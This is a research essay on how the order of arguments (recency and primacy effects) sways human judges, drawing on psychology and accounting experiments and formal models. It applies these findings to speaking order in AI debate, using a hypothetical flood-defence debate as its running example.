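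Experiments with auditors suggest that a final judgment gives less protection against order effects. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* reports four experiments with 251 experienced auditors. When the evidence was one favourable and one unfavourable item, order affected the auditors who responded step by step but not those who responded at the end. With four mixed items, it affected both groups. Hogarth and Einhorn's model would predict this if four items were too many to combine at the end, so the auditors updated their opinions after each item unprompted. But the two-item and four-item results come from separate experiments, so something other than the number of items might explain the difference.

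Familiarity with the task may matter too. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017) describes a 1993 experiment by Kennedy in which people judged whether a company could stay in business. Auditors who gave one judgment at the end showed no recency, but business students did, presumably because the unfamiliar task was harder for them. Having to justify the judgment reduced the recency, which suggests that recency depends partly on effort.

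The evidence on experience is less consistent than this comparison implies. Messier and Tubbs's *Recency effects in belief revision* found that experience reduced recency in individual audit judgments. But in *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, 57 auditors still showed recency when they revised their beliefs after each of four mixed items. Pietsch and Messier also list studies in which experience did not reduce recency, or even increased it. A judge in an AI debate is supposed to know less than the debaters, so Kennedy's students may be a better guide than her auditors. If so, the judge could show recency even when asked for only one verdict.

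A final judgment eliminated any detectable order effect with eight items in Qiao and Lagnado's study, but not with four in the audit study. The number of items alone can't explain this difference. Perhaps two blocks of four, each supporting one side, are easier to remember than evidence that keeps changing sides, as it does in an AI debate.

The same contrast between response modes appears in children. *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series* (Schlottmann, 2018) tested 80 children aged around six and nine. Some judged how good a story character had been all year from Santa's records for four months. Others judged how much treasure a city contained from searches of four of its streets. Each month or street gave either good or bad news. Most children first updated their judgments after every item, then saw the same sequences again and gave one judgment at the end. They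 showed strong recency when they judged after every item and none when they judged only at the end. Sixteen of the older children did the two tasks in the opposite order, with similar results, so practice does not explain the difference.

Schlottmann also measured the weight of each item, meaning how much the judgment changed when that item was good instead of bad. When the children updated, the latest item had a weight of about 50 percent of the scale for six-year-olds and 30 percent for nine-year-olds. She puts the figure for adults at 20 to 30 percent, based on older studies in which people formed attitudes from verbal descriptions. In the step-by-step rule, the weight of the latest item equals its pull when favourable and unfavourable items have the same pull. A pull of 0.3 is therefore at the upper end of the range those adult studies found.

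The constant-pull calculation may instead be wrong about the weight of earlier arguments. With a pull of 0.3, it gives the last turn a weight of 0.30, the one before it 0.21, and the one before that 0.147. In Schlottmann's data, the latest item lost its extra weight as soon as the next one arrived, and all the earlier items had roughly equal weight. If judges of debates behave like this, the closing debater would benefit from speaking second only in the final round, and reversing the speaking order would change the final belief by the difference between the last turn's weight and an ordinary turn's weight. For example, weights of 0.25 and 0.10 give an order effect of 0.15 whether the debate has one round or five.

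None of these experiments found that a final judgment favoured the side that went first. Hogarth and Einhorn's grid predicts such a primacy effect for short series of simple items, and the children's task fits that description better than the criminal case does. Schlottmann notes that classic studies of adults did find primacy in final judgments, which she attributes to people paying less attention to later items. The children may have stayed attentive because their sequences were short and they often said each item aloud. On this evidence, moving from step-by-step judgments to a single verdict can reduce or remove B's advantage, but there is little reason to expect it to give A the advantage.

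### Stories and running adjustments

Qiao and Lagnado explain the lack of an order effect in their end-of-sequence group with the story model, which the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed to explain how jurors decide. According to this model, a juror arranges the evidence into a causal account of what happened and then chooses the verdict that fits it. Evidence about a child's injuries can fit into that account whether the juror heard it on the first day or the last, so order matters less. However, Pennington and Hastie found that order did affect decisions when it made a story easier or harder to construct.

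But the belief-adjustment model can also explain why order made no difference, because its end-of-sequence rule predicts no order effect for a judge with a starting belief. The result does contradict the model's assumption that complex evidence makes people update step by step instead, though Qiao and Lagnado accept that their case may not have been demanding enough to cause that switch. The halfway judgment supports the story model, because participants apparently reconsidered the whole case when the second set of evidence arrived, rather than adjusting the probability they had just given.

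The story model also suits debates about what happened better than debates about what to do. A judge deciding who committed a crime has a past event to reconstruct. In the flood grant debate, the judge could imagine one future in which the wall protects the town and another in which the lowest houses are gone, but still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what the town owes to owners who refuse to leave. These considerations have no causal order, so they are harder to fit into a single story. A single verdict may therefore protect against recency better in debates about what happened than in debates about what ought to be done, though none of these experiments tests this.

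Another of Qiao and Lagnado's findings seems to contradict belief adjustment more directly. At each stage, participants estimated how likely the new evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. The ratio of the two estimates is the participant's own likelihood ratio, which Qiao and Lagnado combined with the participant's previous probability of guilt to calculate what a Bayesian would believe next. In the step-by-step group, participants' actual judgments did not differ significantly from the calculated ones at any particular stage, though they did overall.

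People may have followed Bayes' rule and still shown recency because their likelihood ratios were not fixed. They might have rated an item of defence evidence as stronger when they had just read the whole prosecution case. Their judgments would then be consistent with their own ratings, but those ratings would depend on the order of the evidence.

It is also possible that small errors accumulated. The calculation restarts at every stage from the participant's latest judgment, so it can't detect a gradual drift away from the Bayesian answer. For example, a belief-adjusting judge might start at 0.5 and read four favourable items and then four unfavourable ones, each with a pull of 0.13. If each item would move an undecided Bayesian judge as far as it would move an undecided belief-adjusting one, no single step differs from the Bayesian step by more than 0.04. A difference that small would be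 hard to detect with about forty people in each order. Yet this judge finishes at 0.41, while a Bayesian judge would return to 0.5. The close match at each stage is therefore compatible with the belief-adjustment model.

The match was worse when participants judged a whole set at once. In the mixed version, those who saw the defence's evidence last ended at 0.55, although their own likelihoods implied 0.70. Those who saw the prosecution's evidence last ended at 0.61, although theirs implied 0.49, a gap that fell just short of significance. If both groups had followed their stated likelihoods, they would have shown a primacy effect of about 0.21. The difference between the orders was small because participants departed from their own ratings, so a verdict that does not depend on speaking order can still be poorly reasoned. Participants may have reinterpreted the whole case, as the story model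 suggests, or simply found it hard to rate four pieces of evidence together.

Recency in step-by-step judgments has another explanation that needs neither changing likelihoods nor the contrast assumption. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, asked people to identify a hidden box from beads drawn out of it. One possible box held mostly blue beads and the other mostly green. The proportions were on display, so participants knew how strongly each bead counted as evidence. They gave a probability after each of eight beads, and recent beads influenced them more than earlier ones. The model that Ashinoff and colleagues tested is

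log odds after = ω₁ × log odds before + ω₂ × log likelihood ratio

A Bayesian judge has ω₁ = ω₂ = 1. If ω₁ is less than 1, the judge gives too little weight to what came before, and each new item reduces the influence of every earlier one. In a simulation with ω₁ = 0.88, the first of eight beads has about 41 percent of its original influence by the end.

This model also favours the closing debater. Suppose the judge starts at 0.5 and each argument would move an undecided judge to 0.65. With ω₁ = 0.88 and ω₂ = 1, reversing the speaking order in a three-round debate changes the final belief by about 0.09, compared with 0.156 in the belief-adjustment model. Both models also predict larger changes when new evidence contradicts the current belief. So if B wins more often with judges who update after every turn, that would be good evidence of an order effect but weak evidence for one model over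 the other.

### Judges who report after every round

The human debates in Michael and colleagues come closer to these conditions than a single final verdict does, because the judge gives a probability after each round as well as before the debate starts. The scoring rule rewards honest probabilities. The judge decides when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round, and the human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average.

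But the judge here reports a probability after each round, not after each turn, and sees neither speech until both are ready, even when B writes after A. A judge who reads the two speeches together may weigh them as a pair, much as Qiao and Lagnado's end-of-sequence group weighed four items together. If evenly matched arguments cancel within each pair, their order makes no difference. If the judge instead forms an opinion after reading A and revises it after reading B, the step-by-step formula still applies. We can't tell which of these happened from one probability per round.

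Michael and colleagues report accuracy, confidence and the causes of errors, but they do not compare how often A and B won, so their results cannot confirm recency and can rule out only an extreme version of it. Judges were 84 percent accurate, so if B had the correct answer in half the debates, B would have won only 66 percent of all debates even if every mistake had favoured B.

Most of these judges had no prior view, and their starting probabilities lay between 45 and 55 percent in 91 percent of debates. In about that range, a pull of 0.13 would let speaking order decide an evenly matched three-round debate. But the judges were usually right, which suggests that the debaters were seldom evenly matched, since one of them had the story's evidence on its side. A judge of the flood grant debate might not have evidence that favors one side so clearly.

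A good argument can overcome the disadvantage of speaking first, as it did in one debate that Michael and colleagues reproduce. The question was why a Russian spy in a science fiction story had sold weapons to some Cubans. Debater A said he wanted scapegoats, and Debater B said he wanted to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge's probability for A's answer, which was correct, went from 0.5 to 0.3 after the opening statements, then to 0.6, and finally to 0.99. The judge explained that A's evidence came from later in the story and that B had not disputed it. B had used most of its last turn to supply a quotation the judge had asked for.

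Under the step-by-step rule, the judge's belief can be 0.99 right after B's turn only if that turn had a pull of 0.01 or less. The model allows this, because the judge may have rated the turn as worth almost nothing, but it contradicts the assumption that all of a debater's turns have the same pull. Speaking last helps B little if B uses the turn badly. Michael and colleagues chose this transcript because it was interesting, so we can't tell from it how common such cases are.

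The error analysis by Michael and colleagues contains possible evidence of recency. In 8 percent of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate, so neither debater could respond. Recency would look like this in a single debate, but there were only about 25 wrong verdicts, so 8 percent is roughly two cases. The judge could also have changed sides because of new evidence. Before the main experiment, Michael and colleagues had worried about the opposite bias, and they made the opening statements simultaneous partly because they thought whoever spoke first might frame the question for the judge.

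These per-round reports can also influence the debaters, who see them along with the judge's questions and comments. In the debate about the spy, the judge leaned towards B after the opening statements and asked A to explain why an ambulance mattered, which A did in its next turn. Asking for a judgment in an experiment with fixed evidence can change only how people process that evidence, but in a live debate it can also change what the debaters say next, and may help whichever side is behind.

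The data from these debates are public, so someone could count how often B won. Because the experimenters assigned the answers at random, B winning much more often than A would be evidence that speaking second in each round helped. But B had also read A's latest speech before writing its own, so the result would not show that recency was the cause.

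## How do the length of a debate and the complexity of its arguments change the prediction?

The calculations so far assumed that the judge reacts as strongly to the sixth turn as to the first. Hogarth and Einhorn expect the judge to become less sensitive over a long series of turns, which would shrink or reverse the closing debater's advantage.

### Why sensitivity might fall

A judge may get tired during a long debate and pay less attention to later arguments. Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000), in *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, describe an older theory, the serial integration model, in which people pay less attention to each successive item. They object that the theory doesn't specify what makes attention fall. An alert judge can also become less sensitive to new arguments. After fourteen arguments about the sea wall, the fifteenth is a small part of what the judge has heard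 and may seem to deserve little weight. A break might restore a tired judge's attention, but it wouldn't make a judge who feels the question is settled more sensitive to new arguments.

Forgetting would have the opposite effect, because a judge who forgot the early turns would decide based on the late ones. Wang and colleagues note that in direct comparisons, people's beliefs were largely independent of which items they could recall. However, *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a meta-analysis of order effects in intelligence analysis and other settings, lists reliance on recall among the conditions that probably matter. A judge who can reread the transcript should be less affected by forgetting.

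Hogarth and Einhorn based their prediction about length on earlier experiments. They classified series of 13 to 16 items as neither short nor long. This gap probably reflects the lengths that earlier experimenters happened to choose, since nothing in the adjustment rule changes at 17 items. *Number averaging behavior* (1970) is one earlier report of primacy. In two experiments, people saw a series of numbers and then guessed the average, and early numbers influenced their guesses more than late ones. But because people responded only at the end, the experiments can't separate the effect of a long series from the effect of the response mode.

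### How far sensitivity has to fall

Take a one-round debate between equally good debaters. Whoever speaks first has a pull of a₁, and whoever speaks second has a pull of a₂, so the subscripts mark positions and not debaters. If A opens, the final belief in the wall is

(1 − a₂)[S₀ + a₁(1 − S₀)] = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)S₀ + a₁(1 − a₂)

If B opens, it is

(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)S₀ + a₂

The closing debater's gain is the difference between the two, a₂ − a₁(1 − a₂). The second turn keeps its full pull, while the first keeps only what the second leaves of it. The last word therefore helps only if

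a₂ > a₁/(1 + a₁)

When a judge reacts mildly to each argument, the recency effect is small, and a little fatigue is enough to turn it into primacy. If the first turn has a pull of 0.3, the second turn's pull must stay above about 0.23 for the closing debater to keep the advantage, so the judge's sensitivity can fall by up to 23 percent. If the first turn has a pull of 0.13, the estimate from Qiao and Lagnado's criminal case, the threshold is 0.115, and a fall of 12 percent is enough to give the opening debater the advantage.

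In a longer debate, the final weight of a turn is its pull multiplied by the fraction that each later turn leaves in place. The closing debater's gain is the total weight of the even-numbered turns minus that of the odd-numbered ones. In the table, the first turn has a pull of 0.3, and the pull falls by a fixed percentage after every turn. Negative numbers mean the opening debater gains.

| Fall in pull after each turn | Closing debater's gain, one round | Closing debater's gain, three rounds |
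|---|---|---|
| none | 0.090 | 0.156 |
| 10 percent | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| 20 percent | 0.012 | −0.013 |
| 30 percent | −0.027 | −0.062 |

If the fall is 10 percent per turn, the second and third rounds add almost nothing to the closing debater's advantage. If it is 20 percent, the same judge slightly favours the closing debater in a one-round debate but the opening debater in a three-round debate. In three rounds, the advantage shifts from the closing debater to the opening debater when the fall exceeds about 18 percent per turn.

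Declining sensitivity also makes the judge more realistic, because more of the starting belief survives the debate. With a constant pull of 0.3, about 12 percent of the difference between two judges' starting beliefs remains after three rounds. If the pull starts at 0.3 and falls by 20 percent each turn, about 29 percent remains. A resident who has wanted a sea wall for twenty years is therefore more likely to still want one after the debate.

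The model does not specify the rate of decline, so the grid predicts only a force toward primacy in a long series. Some later summaries omit this qualification. For example, the table of predictions in *The Effects of Information Ordering on Investor Perceptions* (Baird and Zelin, 2000) lists primacy for every long series.

### Experiments with long series

Pinsker (2011) ran three experiments with long series of company news, the first two with undergraduates and the third with nonprofessional investors, and found recency in every condition. El-Gazzar, Saleh and Ibrahim (2018), in *An Examination of Order Effects on Investors' Judgments in an Emerging Market*, report that his evidence for recency was weak when ten good items came before ten bad ones, or the reverse, and strong when there were twenty of each.

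This is roughly what a judge with constant sensitivity would do. If each item has a pull of 0.02, a block of ten has a combined pull of 0.18 and a block of twenty has 0.33. Squaring these gives order effects of 0.03 and 0.11. A steep decline in sensitivity would have reduced or reversed the effect in the longer series. Some decline could still have occurred, because a block of twenty items gives the later side a long uninterrupted run to change the judge's mind. An alternating debate gives neither side such a run, so a smaller decline would produce primacy there.

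Pinsker suggests that investors who actively look for information may not suffer the loss of attention that the model assumes. A debate judge who questions the debaters, as Michael and colleagues' judges could, may stay attentive for the same reason. If so, recency could persist even in debates so long that the grid predicts a shift towards the opening debater.

El-Gazzar and colleagues also describe a 2015 study by Daigle, Pinsker and Pitre, in which people traded shares in an experimental market as a long series of company news came out. The traders gave more weight to early news at first and to recent news later. Declining sensitivity should instead make primacy grow as the series goes on.

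In El-Gazzar and colleagues' own experiment, the earlier news had more influence, but there were only 21 participants in three markets and four items of news. The average price in the good-news-first market was about 7 points lower than in the bad-news-first market before participants received any news, and about 2 points higher at the end. The markets differed more before the news than after it, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of order.

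The meta-analysis in *Predicting Serial Position Effects* concludes that the volume of information probably influences order effects, but that its results undermine key assumptions of the belief-adjustment model. A debate's length may therefore matter without pushing towards primacy as Hogarth and Einhorn expected. Pinsker's results are the clearest reason not to tell the designer of a long debate that speaking first is an advantage.

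### Adding turns and splitting turns

A debate can get longer because the debaters have more to say or because they split the same arguments into smaller pieces. Even if sensitivity stays constant, these changes have opposite effects on the closing debater's gain.

Adding fresh turns of equal strength increases the gain, as the formula for several rounds showed. To see the effect of splitting, suppose that everything a side has to say has a total pull of c, and that the side divides it equally among T turns. Each turn then has a pull of

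x = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/T)

and the closing debater's gain becomes

[1 − (1 − c)²] × x/(2 − x)

The part in square brackets does not depend on the number of rounds. The other part shrinks as the turns get smaller.

| Rounds | Gain when each round adds turns with a pull of 0.3 | Gain when each side splits content with a total pull of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.134 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.156 | 0.030 |
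| 6 | 0.174 | 0.015 |

The more the closing debater can say after its opponent's last turn, the greater its advantage. If B closes and makes its whole case for buy-outs in one turn, A cannot weaken any of it afterwards. If B spreads the case over three turns, A's later turns reduce the effect of the first two, and only the last third of the case keeps its full effect. Separating a trial into two blocks of evidence increased recency for the same reason.

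Adding rounds of new arguments affects verdicts differently from splitting the same arguments over more rounds. In a three-round debate with new arguments in each turn, speaking order decides the winner between evenly matched debaters whatever the judge believes at the start. When the debaters spread a one-round debate over three rounds, order decides the winner only for starting beliefs between about 0.47 and 0.53. A designer therefore can't judge the advantage of speaking last from the number of rounds alone. An extra round would be closer to splitting if the debate limits total words, and closer to adding if it limits the words in each turn.

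Splitting also makes the closing debater's advantage easier to reverse. Each turn now has a pull of about 0.11, and the opening debater gains the advantage if sensitivity falls by about 9 percent per turn, half the fall needed with full turns.

Real arguments don't always divide neatly. B's claim that the national government will match any money spent on buy-outs might take a paragraph to explain, and a third of that paragraph would not persuade anyone. Debaters would also use the extra turns to answer each other, which would change the content. An experimenter could test the prediction about splitting with prepared arguments, but a live debate would mix the effect of splitting with the effect of more replies.

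### What counts as an item

Whether a series is short or long depends on what counts as an item. Baird and Zelin used a company president's letter to shareholders and treated its 12 sentences as 12 items, the most that a short series can have. By that standard, almost every debate is long. The next table applies several ways of counting to the six-turn flood grant debate.

| What counts as an item | Number of items | Series | Prediction if the items are complex |
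|---|---|---|---|
| A side's whole case | 2 | Short | Recency |
| A turn | 6 | Short | Recency |
| A claim, with two in each turn | 12 | Short | Recency |
| A claim, with three in each turn | 18 | Long | Force toward primacy |
| A sentence, with five in each turn | 30 | Long | Force toward primacy |

If each claim counts as an item, adding a third claim to each turn changes the model's prediction from an advantage for B to a shift towards A, even though neither debater speaks more often. Treating a side's whole case as one item makes sense for a trial, where one case follows the other. In an alternating debate, the two cases overlap, so neither has a definite position in the order.

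Counting claims instead of turns changes the prediction only because the model ties the decline in sensitivity to the number of items. If sensitivity were constant, three consecutive claims from A, each with a pull of about 0.11, would move the judge as far as one turn with a pull of 0.3, because each claim closes its fraction of the remaining distance to certainty. But if sensitivity falls by 5 percent after each item, the judge has 77 percent of the original sensitivity by the last of six turns and 42 percent by the last of 18 claims.

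The right unit for measuring a debate's length is presumably whatever the judge takes in before revising the belief. Asking for a probability after every turn encourages the judge to treat the turn as the unit. A judge who gives only a final verdict might revise after each claim, each turn or each exchange between the debaters, and the verdict alone isn't enough to tell which. Sarnoff studied how people draw conclusions from a sequence of signals, and concludes from experimental data that participants process the signals in aggregate. If judges of debates do this too, counting every claim would overstate the debate's length.

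### Complex arguments

Complexity matters most when a short series of arguments ends in a single verdict. In that case, the grid predicts primacy for simple arguments and recency for complex ones. This prediction assumes that a judge who finds it too hard to keep several complex arguments in mind will adjust their belief after each one.

If the judge gives one verdict after a short debate, A therefore benefits from keeping the exchange simple enough to take in at once, while B benefits from making it more complex. B could fill its last turn with discount rates and eligibility rules, which might make the judge process the debate piece by piece. But an argument the judge can't follow may also do little to persuade, so B could lose more from being obscure than it gains from recency.

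Baird and Zelin describe information as complex when there is a lot of it or it is unfamiliar, and as simple when there is little of it and the task is familiar. The first part of this definition overlaps with length, so the same debate can support opposite predictions depending on how its items are counted. For example, B's explanation of the matching scheme might cover who qualifies, when the town must apply and how much it must pay, which could count as one complex item or three simple ones. If every turn is like this, counting each turn as one item gives a short, complex series and recency, while counting each as three gives a long series of 18 simple items and a force toward primacy.

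Familiarity, however, depends on the judge. The same transcript could belong in different cells for an engineer who has built sea walls and a resident who has never read a planning document. AI debate deliberately uses judges who know less than the debaters, so arguments on technical questions are more likely to be classified as complex than as simple.

Baird and Zelin's experiment is one of the few direct tests of the conditions in which the model predicts an advantage for the opening side. They gave 92 part-time MBA students a letter with six sentences of good news about a company and six of bad news. Some read the good paragraph first and others the bad one, and all rated the company at the end. On a seven-point scale, students who read the good news first rated past performance at 4.04 and future prospects at 3.59, compared with 3.77 and 3.35 for the others. The model predicts this primacy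 effect for a short, simple series with a single response, but none of the response-mode experiments with criminal cases, audits or children produced it.

The effect was small to medium, and Baird and Zelin used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. In a two-tailed test, the difference in future prospects would still be significant by the usual standard, but the difference in past performance would not (about p = 0.08). They also tested only one cell of the grid, so their result can't show that complex items would have reversed the effect. The letter also had a single author, so a shareholder may read its opening paragraph as the company's summary of the year, whereas a debate judge knows that the opening speech comes from one side.

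The audit experiments described earlier loosely fit the claim about complexity. Final judgments showed recency with four items but not with two, and among business students but not among auditors. In both comparisons, recency appeared where the task was probably harder. But adding items also makes a series longer, and students differ from auditors in more than their familiarity with the task. Most of the other studies reviewed in *Belief Revision in Accounting* do not consider how such factors interact, so they help little.

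One study of tax specialists goes against the idea that familiarity reduces order effects. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts asked professionals about tax treatments on which the rules were ambiguous. The order of the information affected only the experienced professionals, while the client's preference affected only the inexperienced ones. Perhaps the inexperienced professionals favoured the client's preferred answer so strongly that they gave little weight to evidence against it. In the belief-adjustment model, a judge who ignores one side shows no recency. A novice judge of an AI debate might likewise show no order effect because they favoured one answer from the start, which would be no better than an order effect.

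### Practice and confidence

Practice can also make a judge's sensitivity low from the start of a debate. Wang and colleagues had 140 undergraduates identify aircraft from two clues in a naval task much like the one Zhang and colleagues used. The students completed four blocks of 36 training decisions and could check the plane's true identity after each decision. They took a short test before the training and after each block.

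Before training, the students' belief that a plane with conflicting clues was friendly ended at 41.9 out of 100 when the reassuring clue came first and 50.8 when it came last. A pull of about 0.3 for each clue would produce this difference. The recency effect remained after one block of training but had disappeared after the third. In two of the three groups, the students' beliefs also changed significantly less in response to each clue. Wang and colleagues conclude that people become less sensitive to new evidence as their confidence rises, and that order effects disappear as a result.

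This agrees with the formula for one round, in which the effect of order depends on the product of the two pulls. Halving both pulls from 0.3 to 0.15 reduces the effect from 0.09 to about 0.02. However, weaker pulls cannot produce primacy if they are the same for both turns, because primacy requires sensitivity to fall between the first turn and the last. Speaking order should therefore affect a practised judge less. A judge who loses interest halfway through could start to favour the opening debater.

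Other experiments cast doubt on whether practice removes order effects. Zhang and colleagues found order effects after 50 training decisions, but that may be too few, since Wang and colleagues still found recency after 36 decisions and no longer found it by 108. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' result. In its three experiments, people learned from examples to classify planes as hostile or commercial, and the results generally confirmed Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions. Tubbs and colleagues had also found that recency persisted after a different kind of training.

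Even if practice works, it may not be available to judges of the most difficult debates. The students could find out whether each plane had been friendly, but a judge could hear a hundred debates like the one about the flood grant without learning how much each kind of argument is worth. Such a judge might become more confident without having a record of correct decisions to justify that confidence.

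### The number of rounds in AI debates

Researchers have varied the length of AI debates, but mostly to test whether extra rounds make the judge more accurate. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and found little effect on the judges' accuracy. Newer models have long since replaced Gemini Pro 1.5, their main debater, and GPT-3.5, one of their judges. Accuracy can also stay the same even if the closing debater's advantage changes.

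In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model, the proposer, solved programming and logic problems. A second model, the critic, saw each solution and chose whether to agree with it. Both then made speeches over two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In a short version without the speeches, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's initial position.

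Elasky and colleagues tested five combinations of debater and judge. In three of them, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with hearing only from the proposer. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The researchers conclude that a single independent critique provides most of the benefit at a lower cost.

Their result is a good reason to question whether extra rounds are worthwhile, but it doesn't test the belief-adjustment model. The proposer and critic wrote their speeches in each round simultaneously, so neither spoke last. They could also agree, in which case the judge had no opposing arguments to weigh. The score averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so it doesn't measure how often the judge sided with whoever spoke in a particular position.

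The subject matter also limits how far the result applies. When a critic produces an input that makes a program fail, the judge can check it, and another speech about the program adds little. In the model's terms, the later turns barely change the judge's belief. The flood grant debate has no equivalent check for how much risk the residents ought to accept, so the fifth and sixth turns may still move the judge. Elasky and colleagues treat it as an untested hypothesis that debate would work the same way on questions that are harder to verify.

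## When does the last speaker win because of the rebuttal and not because of recency?

Suppose A's main argument for the sea wall is a cost estimate, and B uses the last turn to show that the estimate comes from a different town. The belief-adjustment model treats B's point as one more item against the wall. But the point also shows that an argument the judge already counted in A's favour was worth nothing, and the model has no step for correcting that earlier adjustment.

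### Why a fixed value cannot represent a rebuttal

Hogarth and Einhorn's rule rates each item once and then keeps only the updated belief. If B's rebuttal cancels A's argument and adds nothing else, the judge should return to the belief held before A spoke. The table shows how much pull B's turn would need to do this if A's argument had a pull of 0.3.

| Starting belief in the wall | Belief after A's argument | Pull that restores the starting belief |
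|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The model needs three different strengths for the same rebuttal of the same argument, and the contrast assumption makes the mismatch worse. With a constant pull of 0.3, B's turn lowers the belief of the judge who started at 0.9 by 0.28, when it should fall by only 0.03. It lowers the belief of the judge who started at 0.2 by 0.13, when it should fall by 0.24.

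An experimenter could let a rebuttal's rating depend on what the judge had already read, but the model would then fit the result without predicting it. The model also has no term for the reply A would have made if given another turn.

### Three sources of a last-speaker advantage

If B wins after speaking last, reading order may be the reason. This recency effect is the only one of the three sources that appears in the belief-adjustment model.

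B also benefits from seeing the opponent's argument first. It can ignore the points that A has defended well and attack the weakest one.

Finally, A cannot reply to B's last turn, so A could not correct the outdated claim about matching funds. Carro and colleagues attributed the second debater's advantage in their 2025 experiments to these last two sources, but a judge with a recency bias would also favour the second debater.

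Different settings contain different combinations of these sources.

| Setting | Reading order | Seeing the opponent's argument | Immunity from reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed evidence in two orders | Yes | No | No |
| Simultaneous debate | Yes | Equal for both | Equal for both |
| Pixel game of Irving and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sequential debate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Irving and colleagues gave a general argument that moving second is an advantage in the pixel game. Any plan a player could follow when moving first is also available when moving second, because the player can ignore the opponent's moves. But this argument requires a judge whose verdict doesn't depend on order. A human judge reading speeches might be so impressed by the opening that B, speaking second, loses more from primacy than it gains from seeing A's argument.

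Much of the second player's advantage in that game depended on the liar's freedom to change which false digit it claimed. When each program revealed two pixels instead of three, the honest program won 17.4 percentage points more often moving second than first if the liar did not have to name a false digit in advance, but only 2.9 points more often if it did.

### One round with a stronger closing turn

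In the earlier one-round debate with equal pulls of 0.3, the judge's belief went from 0.5 to 0.65 and then to 0.455. Suppose B's turn instead has a pull of 0.4 because it answers A directly. The belief then ends at 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39. Of the total tilt of 0.11 towards B, 0.045 comes from order and 0.065 from the rebuttal.

The rebuttal's share has two parts. Suppose A could have replied and corrected one figure in B's turn, reducing that turn's pull to 0.34. The belief would then have ended at 0.429. B therefore gained 0.026 from seeing A's argument and 0.039 because A could not reply.

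If A closes instead, with the same advantages, the belief ends at 0.61. Reversing the roles changes the belief by 0.22, of which recency accounts for only 0.09. Someone who attributed the whole change to recency would estimate the pull of each turn at 0.47 and think the judge far more impressionable than they were.

A judge with no recency bias would also move towards B. Suppose a Bayesian judge gives each argument the strength it would have for an undecided belief-adjusting judge. Two equal arguments leave this judge's belief at 0.5, but B's stronger closing turn lowers it to 0.443. The rebuttal shifts the belief by 0.057 here and by 0.065 in the earlier calculation, so the split between rebuttal and recency depends on which effect we remove first. B may deserve some of this gain, since a judge should change their mind if B has found a real mistake.

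### A last-mover advantage with an unbiased judge

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proved that speaking last can help even when both debaters argue optimally and the judge has no order bias. They used a simplified game called a feature debate, which works as follows:

- The world consists of features, each with a value from 0 to 1. The question asks for the value of some function f of these features, also from 0 to 1.
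- Both debaters know every feature. Each names an answer, a₁ or a₂, and a random draw decides who argues first.
- The debaters alternate, with N turns each. In each turn, a debater reveals one new feature. The model leaves out lies, because the opponent could point one out and the judge could check it.
- The judge knows how probable each possible world is, updates correctly on the 2N revealed features, and ends with an expected value f̂.
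- Each debater's payoff is the opponent's distance from f̂ minus its own.

Let L be the value of f̂ under optimal play when the first speaker wants it high and the second wants it low. Let H be the value when the first speaker wants it low and the second wants it high. With one turn each, where i is the first speaker's choice of feature and j the second's,

L = maxᵢ minⱼ f̂(i, j) and H = minᵢ maxⱼ f̂(i, j)

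L is never greater than H, because the second speaker can adapt to the first speaker's choice. Kovařík and Carey show that the optimal answers are exactly those between L and H. They also show that if both answers lie in this range, the second speaker's expected payoff is |a₁ − a₂| (Corollary 11).

If the debater with the higher answer argues second, the judge ends at H, which is at or above both answers, so this debater is closer to the judge by the difference between the two answers. If the debater with the lower answer argues second, the judge ends at L, which is at or below both answers, and that debater is closer by the same amount. Both answers lie between L and H, so the advantage can be as large as δ = H − L.

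The same gap limits how accurate the debate can be. Both L and H are optimal answers, so even if the truth lies halfway between them, an optimal debater may give an answer δ/2 away from it. Kovařík and Carey conclude that a debate is probably unreliable if reversing the order makes a large difference.

A debate can be unreliable even when speaking order doesn't affect the result. Suppose an answer is correct only if eleven facts all hold, each debater has ten turns, and the judge thinks each fact is equally likely to hold or not. The honest debater can establish only ten of the facts, and the opponent can talk about something else. The judge ends at 0.5 whichever debater speaks last, although the correct value is 1.

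### A small example

One of Kovařík and Carey's models of stalling pairs a possible problem with a possible fix. Two such pairs are enough to produce a large last-mover advantage in a debate about whether the sea wall will work. The ground may be soft, which matters unless the design includes deep piles. The river may flood the town from behind, which matters unless the town has a pumping station. The judge treats these four claims as independent and gives each a probability of 0.1. All four are true, so the wall will work. Each debater can reveal one fact.

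The judge starts with a belief of 0.83 in the wall. If A opens, its best move is to reveal the piles, which raises the belief to 0.91. B then reveals that the river may flood, and the belief falls to 0.10, the probability that the town has a pumping station. The town does have one, but A has no turn left to say so.

If B opens with the soft ground, the judge's belief falls to 0.09, then rises to 0.91 when A answers with the piles. The gap between the two orders is 0.81, even though neither debater lied and the judge updated correctly on each fact.

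If the ground were the only possible problem, A could open with the piles and speaking order wouldn't matter. With two turns each, A could mention both the piles and the pumping station, and the judge would end at 1 in either order. B has the advantage in the one-turn debate because there are more possible objections than A has turns to answer.

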